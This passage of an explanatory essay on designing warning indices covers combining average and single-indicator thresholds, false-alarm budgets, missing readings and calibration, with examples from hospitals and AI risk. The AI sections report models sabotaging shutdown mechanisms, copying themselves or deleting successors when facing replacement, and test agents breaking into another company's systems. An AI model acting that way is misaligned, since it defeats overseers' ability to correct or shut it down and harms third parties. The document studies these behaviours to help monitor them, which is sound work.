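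*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, makes the related criticism that the framework doesn't state how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". A company can set a precise threshold for danger and still leave itself free to decide how much protection is enough.

### Warning levels for loss of control

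Capability thresholds concern what one company's model can do, whereas *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes combining evidence of what many AI systems actually do. The paper, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse a system's unauthorised actions.

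They list seven indicators: scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only resembled the intended one in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The evidence determines one of six levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
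| 1, Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or setting; or signs that are becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
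| 5, Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale; or a system has successfully pursued the wrong goals by itself, with effects that spread through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

Either an isolated incident or a set of converging findings can raise the level to 2. Counting converging findings makes sense for a danger that may build up gradually, where no single experiment is conclusive. But findings can also converge because they share a flaw. In one set of experiments that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage in later tests, though some models still did it. Five studies that used the same unclear instructions would all have produced alarming results for the same reason.

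The levels also overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which models that expected to be replaced sometimes copied themselves to another server or deleted their successors. The paper classifies this behavior as both scheming and self-preservation. It fits Level 1 because it happened in research, Level 2 because the shutdown experiments also point to self-preservation, and Level 3 because two indicators appeared in the same system. A rule that the highest matching level applies would settle this, but the paper doesn't give one or take a position on the current level.

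The July break-in at Hugging Face is even harder to classify. The agents were taking part in a test, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into another company's real systems, and measurable harm is one of the signs of Level 4. It isn't clear whether Level 4 requires all of the signs listed first under it or only one. If it requires all of them, an accident that does serious harm but shows only one sign could stay at Level 2 as an "isolated incident". If one is enough, a laboratory finding of strategic concealment could put the whole world at Level 4.

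Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that dangerous systems may already be widely used by Level 4, so waiting for signs to converge could mean acting too late. They leave the choice of countermeasures to later publications, so for now a higher level doesn't require any action.

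## Rules that use both an average and single thresholds

A mixed rule, with one threshold for the aggregate and another for each indicator, can detect both a danger that raises every indicator slightly and one that raises a single indicator sharply. But either kind of threshold can trigger a false alarm, so each has to be stricter than it would be if used alone.

### Splitting the false-alarm budget

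Suppose the people who run an index accept false alarms in 5% of checks made during quiet periods. They can allow the sum of the indicators to trigger a false alarm in 2.5% of those checks, and the highest single reading to trigger one in another 2.5%. The total false alarm rate then can't exceed 5%, even if the two triggers are correlated.

In the earlier example of ten independent, normally distributed indicators, the sum has a standard deviation of 3.16 in quiet times. It exceeds 1.96 standard deviations 2.5% of the time, so its alarm line is $1.96 \times 3.16 = 6.20$. For the highest reading, each indicator needs a false-alarm rate $q$ such that

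$$1-(1-q)^{10} = 0.025, \qquad q \approx 0.25\%$$

which puts the critical threshold at 2.80.

If a danger raises all ten indicators by 0.8, the sum averages 8 and passes its line with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{8-6.20}{3.16}\right) = \Phi(0.57) \approx 72\%$$

If a danger raises one indicator by 4, that indicator stays below 2.80 about 11.6% of the time, and the other nine all stay below 2.80 about 97.7% of the time. The highest reading therefore triggers the alarm in about 89% of cases ($1 - 0.116 \times 0.977$).

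The mixed rule detects slightly more than the better of its two triggers, because each catches some cases that the other misses:

| What the danger does | Sum trigger at 2.5% | Maximum trigger at 2.5% | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all ten indicators by 0.8 | 72% | 20% | 73% |
| Raises three indicators by 2 | 48% | 52% | 67% |
| Raises one indicator by 4 | 24% | 89% | 90% |

Used alone with the full 5% false-alarm rate, the sum would detect 81% in the first row and the maximum would detect 93% in the last. The mixed rule detects eight points less in the first row and three points less in the last, but it detects more than either in the middle row. Its actual false-alarm rate is about 4.6%, because the two triggers sometimes go off at the same quiet check.

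The split doesn't have to be equal. Giving the maximum 4% and the sum 1% raises the maximum trigger's detection rate in the last row from 89% to 92%, but lowers the sum trigger's rate in the first row from 72% to 58%. A builder would need to be fairly sure that the danger will show up in one indicator before choosing that split.

Adding an override to an existing index while leaving both triggers at a 5% false-alarm rate produces false alarms in about 9% of quiet checks. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) similarly warns against running all nine of its tests and picking the smallest unadjusted p-value.

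The workload from a given false-alarm rate also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms daily, as *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) calculates for industrial plants. A rate of 5% would mean 144 a day. At the same 5%, a dashboard updated monthly would give one false alarm every 20 months on average.

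### Published tests that combine a sum and a maximum

Statisticians have built tests on this principle for much larger sets of variables. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, combined the sum of the squared readings with the largest squared reading. They proved that the two become nearly independent as the number of normally distributed variables grows, provided that the variables are not very strongly correlated. Each trigger can then have a false-alarm rate of $1-\sqrt{0.95}$, or 2.53%, instead of 2.5%, while the overall rate stays at 5%. The 2.5% rate doesn't depend on the proof, so a builder with only ten indicators can use it and lose almost nothing.

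In simulations with 200 to 600 correlated variables, the test combining the sum and the maximum had false-alarm rates between 3.3% and 7.5%, against a target of 5%. It detected shifts about as often as a test using only the maximum when few variables had shifted, and almost as often as a test using only the sum when many had.

The combined test also did well on real data. In random samples of 100 months of returns on 374 large American stocks, many of which beat the risk-free rate slightly, the sum detected these excess returns in 86% of samples, the maximum in 52% and the combined test in 83%. In a Chinese phone retailer's records of advertising on 164 search keywords, only about two keywords clearly affected revenue. The p-value was 0.006 for the maximum, 0.14 for the sum and 0.011 for the combined test, so averaging alone would have missed the effect.

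Strong correlation is harder to handle. If the ten indicators in the example have a correlation of 0.3, the sum's alarm line must rise to 11.9 to keep its false-alarm rate at 2.5%, and the sum then detects a shift of 0.8 in all ten only 26% of the time. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, applies the sum-and-maximum recipe to many other problems and treats strong correlation separately because the usual alarm lines fail in that case.

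One popular solution is the Cauchy combination, which Liu and Xie (2018) designed to give accurate p-values however the tests are correlated, especially when the p-values are very small. With equal weights for the sum's p-value $P_S$ and the maximum's $P_M$, it calculates

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\cot(\pi P_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cot(\pi P_M)$$

and raises the alarm when $T$ is high enough. *Testing Alpha in High-Dimensional Conditional Time-Varying Factor Models with Dependent Observations* (2026) extends the method to data in which each reading depends on earlier ones, as house prices and hunger rates do.

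For an override, though, the formula has a serious flaw, because it brings back compensability: low readings can offset a high one. A p-value of 0.01 gives a cotangent of 31.8, and a p-value of 0.99 gives −31.8. Suppose one indicator reads 3.1 and the other nine are about 1.2 below their usual levels. The maximum's p-value is then about 0.01 and the sum's about 0.99, so they cancel, and the combined p-value is about 0.5. A mixed rule with two separate thresholds would raise the alarm in this case. Because of this cancellation, Zhao and Feng guarantee that the combined test works when only one of the two tests does, provided that the other doesn't pull the total down without limit.

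Fan, Liao and Yao (2013), in *Power Enhancement in High Dimensional Cross-Sectional Tests*, instead add a penalty-like component to the aggregate. This component is almost always zero unless a few readings are extreme. When Feng and colleagues simulated this test, it gave very few false alarms but detected fewer shifts than their own test, because the added component stayed at zero unless the shift was very large.

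*High-dimensional change-point detection with sparse alternatives* (2013) uses an explicit mixed rule to look for changes in many series at once. In a sensor network, the single-threshold part of such a rule can run without sending any data, because each sensor can compare its own reading with its own threshold, according to *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024). An override built this way would keep working if the connection to the central index failed.

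### Choosing the thresholds and the alarm level

A false-alarm budget controls how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, not how dangerous a breach is. For an alarm to mean the same thing whichever trigger causes it, each critical threshold should be set at the level where a single breach carries the same risk as an aggregate score that just triggers the alarm. Jarvis and colleagues proposed a similar approach for vital signs.

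For example, harm might follow 2% of the checks at which the average is exactly 60. The builder then takes only the checks with an average below 60 and looks for the reading on the fifth indicator at which harm also follows 2% of the time. The builder leaves out the checks with a high average because they would have raised the alarm anyway and would make the fifth indicator look more dangerous than it is alone. If no reading on an indicator reaches 2%, that indicator gets no override.

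The drawback is that this needs a lot of data. If 10 of 500 lone breaches were followed by harmful events, the estimated risk would be 2%, but the true risk could easily be anywhere from 1% to nearly 4%. If a lone breach occurs once in a thousand checks, finding 500 takes half a million checks, which a large hospital can supply but a central bank can't.

A breach of a single threshold can trigger a minimum alarm level that is below the highest one. This limits the damage from one faulty reading, and the average can still raise the level if other indicators are also high. However, the minimum may be too low for a danger that moves quickly. A second, more extreme threshold with a higher minimum would help, but the builder would have even fewer cases to set it from.

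### Confirming an alarm and lifting it

Measuring again before a costly response can remove most false alarms. Suppose one check in a thousand is dangerous, and a breach appears in 90% of dangerous checks and 1% of safe ones. After one breach, the chance of danger is about 8%. If a second, independent measurement also shows a breach, the chance rises to 89%. However, requiring both breaches reduces the share of dangers detected from 90% to 81% and delays detection.

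But if half of the false breaches come from a persistent fault, such as a stuck sensor, two breaches in a row mean only a 14% chance of danger. It is therefore better to measure with a different method and take cheap precautions while waiting.

A persistence rule triggers an alarm only if the reading stays past its threshold for some time. In the version for business processes described in *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), the predicted risk must stay above the threshold for a set number of consecutive events. Hospital monitors use a delay in seconds instead, and many of their alarms are brief. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites a finding that a 14-second delay halved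 false alarms in intensive care and a 19-second delay cut alarms by two thirds.

Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, simulated such delays with 94,575 hours of readings from 3,430 patients on general wards. With the alarm set at an oxygen saturation of 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut the number of alarms by 44%. But Welch and colleagues, who worked for the monitor's manufacturer, didn't check whether any of the suppressed alarms had mattered.

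Missed dangers are easier to count in a simulation. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) monitored 20 possible connections in a simulated network over 151 overlapping periods. With a fairly strict threshold, 90% of the runs in which nothing changed gave at least one false alarm, because there were so many chances for one. Raising the threshold and requiring signals to persist longer reduced this to 10%, but the strictest rule missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

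The alarm should also clear at a lower level than the one that starts it, which engineers call hysteresis. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, starts a high alarm when a reading reaches a threshold $L$ and clears it only when the reading falls below $L - h$. With a threshold of 90 and $h = 10$, readings of 91, 88, 92, 87 and 79 produce one alarm, which ends at 79. Without the gap, they would produce two. The drawback is that if the reading settles at 82 after an alarm starts, the alarm stays on indefinitely, even though 82 is too low to start one.

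### Missing readings and published components

An index that gives a missing reading zero points treats it as normal, so any resulting error makes the patient's score too low. Baeyens and colleagues scored missing vital signs this way when they had no recent reading to use instead. Studies that test a score often avoid the problem by using only complete sets of readings, as *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* did in its main analysis, so their error rates may not hold when nurses leave out a reading.

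The safer choice is to treat a missing reading as unknown. One hospital tool does this by showing "Missing Data" in place of a score, according to *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*. But withholding the score could hide a critical reading that staff do have. A mixed rule can still check every available reading against its own threshold and show the average as a range, calculated with the missing readings at their lowest and highest possible values.

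There is good evidence that a missing test result can sometimes be reassuring. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, studied an AI-based warning score in a Korean hospital. More than 80% of patients who stayed stable had no lactate test, compared with 7% of those who deteriorated, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for patients who seemed well. When the software filled the gaps with normal values, it ranked a deteriorating patient above a stable one about 92% of the time. With a standard statistical method for estimating the missing values, the figure fell to 83%. Several of the researchers worked for the company behind the score, but the explanation is plausible. It depends on an expert having looked at the patient and decided against the test, so it doesn't apply when nobody has looked.

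The index's publisher should report each indicator's reading beside the total. Users can then see which indicator caused an alarm, and outsiders can notice one that stays just below its threshold. But people may start to react to any high reading, which amounts to an unofficial override with no agreed threshold. Marking the critical threshold next to each reading should reduce that problem.

### An invented AI dashboard

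The following dashboard is invented, including its levels and deadlines. It rates one AI model from 0 to 100 on cyber capability, help with biological weapons, automation of AI research, manipulation, and resistance to human control. As in dashboard A, the model scores 95 on cyber capability and 20 on each of the other four.

| Level | What sets it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Routine | None of the conditions below | Normal testing |
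| 1, Check | A reading that is missing, or that may be 90 or more but is unconfirmed | Test again within 14 days, with no wider release until then |
| 2, Restrict | One confirmed reading of 90 or more, or an average of at least 60 | Limit the dangerous functions to vetted users and tighten security |
| 3, Stop | Two confirmed readings of 90 or more, or an average of at least 80 | Withdraw the model |

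The highest level that applies is the one that counts. Dashboard B, with five readings of 62, would be at Level 2 because of its average. These are the results for dashboard A in three cases:

| Case | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber reading of 95 is confirmed | 35 | 2 |
| The cyber reading is anywhere from 55 to 95, depending on the scoring | 27 to 35 | 1 |
| The cyber reading is confirmed, but two other readings are missing | 27 to 67 | 2, with 3 not ruled out |

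In the first case, a second team gets the same result with a different set of tests. The developer limits the model's advanced cyber functions to vetted users and protects the model better against theft, but doesn't restrict its other uses. A persistence rule would make little sense here, because a model's abilities don't fluctuate the way a patient's pulse does. A later low score for the same model would more likely mean that the testers had done a worse job. The developer should lift the restriction only after changing the model and getting scores below 80 on two new tests.

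In the second case, the testers disagree about what counts as success, a problem that has already affected real measurements of AI. Taking the midpoint of 75 would end the alarm without settling the disagreement. The level is 1, so the developer holds back any wider release while the testers agree on a scoring rule and rerun the test. If they haven't settled the disagreement after 14 days, the highest defensible score applies and the level rises to 2. The testers should first check what produced the 95. If it came from attacks that really worked, the reading is confirmed and there is no reason to wait. If the testers counted answers that the model had found online, the lower figure may be right.

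A rough estimate of the odds can show whether Level 1 is enough in the meantime. Suppose the testers estimate a 30% chance that the true reading is above 90, and a 5% chance that an unrestricted model above 90 would cause serious harm during the wait. The overall risk of harm is then 1.5%. If restricting the model would prevent that harm, and the harm would be 50 times as bad as the restriction, restricting is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2%, so checking is enough. If the testers instead estimate a 50% chance that the true reading is above 90, the risk is 2.5% and the developer should restrict the model immediately.

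In the third case, nobody has results for manipulation or resistance to human control. Entering zeros for them would give a reassuring average of 27, and leaving them out would give 45, but the real average could be as high as 67. The confirmed cyber reading already puts the model at Level 2 or higher, so the developer applies the cyber restrictions immediately. It also runs the missing tests within 14 days and doesn't release the model more widely until they are done, because a second reading above 90 would mean Level 3.

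If the deadline passes without results, the rule has to count the missing readings as breaches, or a developer could avoid Level 3 by never running the tests. Counting them this way would be harsh on a developer whose testing equipment had broken down, so an independent reviewer might be allowed to grant one extension.

### Calibrating without a catastrophe to learn from

The risks in that example are guesses. Equal-risk calibration requires a record of harm at different readings, which doesn't exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Even if 100 comparable models have caused no catastrophe, the risk per model could be as high as about 3%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. That record is too short to distinguish a risk of 2%, which might justify restrictions, from one of 0.01%.

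The builder can still measure how the indicators behave in quiet times, including how often they pass 90 and how much they change when a test is repeated. Welch and colleagues set their alarm limits this way because serious events are rare on general wards. They recommend limits that only the highest 0.5% to 1% and the lowest 0.5% to 1% of readings pass. When they tried their settings in a hospital that had not supplied any of the original data, there were 10.6 alarms per patient per day in total, close to the predicted 10.3.

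That agreement reflects large errors in opposite directions that cancelled out. Blood pressure caused 7.6 alarms a day instead of the predicted 1.9, while heart rate caused 1.2 instead of 4.2. A limit of this kind also flags unusual readings, which may not be dangerous. If every new AI model is better at hacking than the last, each will score in the top 1% of past readings when it appears, whether or not it can do serious damage.

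Expert judgement can fill part of the gap. The builder could show experts dashboard B and ask how high a lone cyber reading would have to be to worry them as much. If five experts answered 75, 85, 90, 90 and 97, the median of 90 would be a reasonable threshold, and the builder should publish the spread with it. This method measures equal concern, which is only a substitute for equal risk. The experts have never seen the catastrophe either, so they may all be wrong in the same direction, and they don't get the regular feedback that corrects weather forecasters.

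Near misses, such as an AI agent breaking into a real company's systems during a test, provide more cases. An index builder could check which readings were high before each one. But nobody knows how many near misses there are for each catastrophe, or whether the same indicators come before both. Developers that investigate and disclose their incidents will also appear more dangerous than those that don't.

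Baeyens and colleagues faced a similar problem with frail patients, because most of the events they counted were urgent treatments. Their new score clearly outperformed the National Early Warning Score across all events, but its lead on the 31 life-threatening events was smaller and could have been due to chance. Counting milder events made the comparison possible but didn't show which score better predicts life-threatening ones.

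Testers can simulate as many disasters as they want. For example, they can let a model attack a copy of a company's network and record the lowest cyber reading at which the attacks succeed. They can also feed invented sets of readings into the dashboard to see which ones it misses. Both tests can help find a threshold that is clearly too high. However, the resulting detection rates depend on which dangers the testers thought to simulate and on how closely the copy resembles the real network, including the people who defend it.
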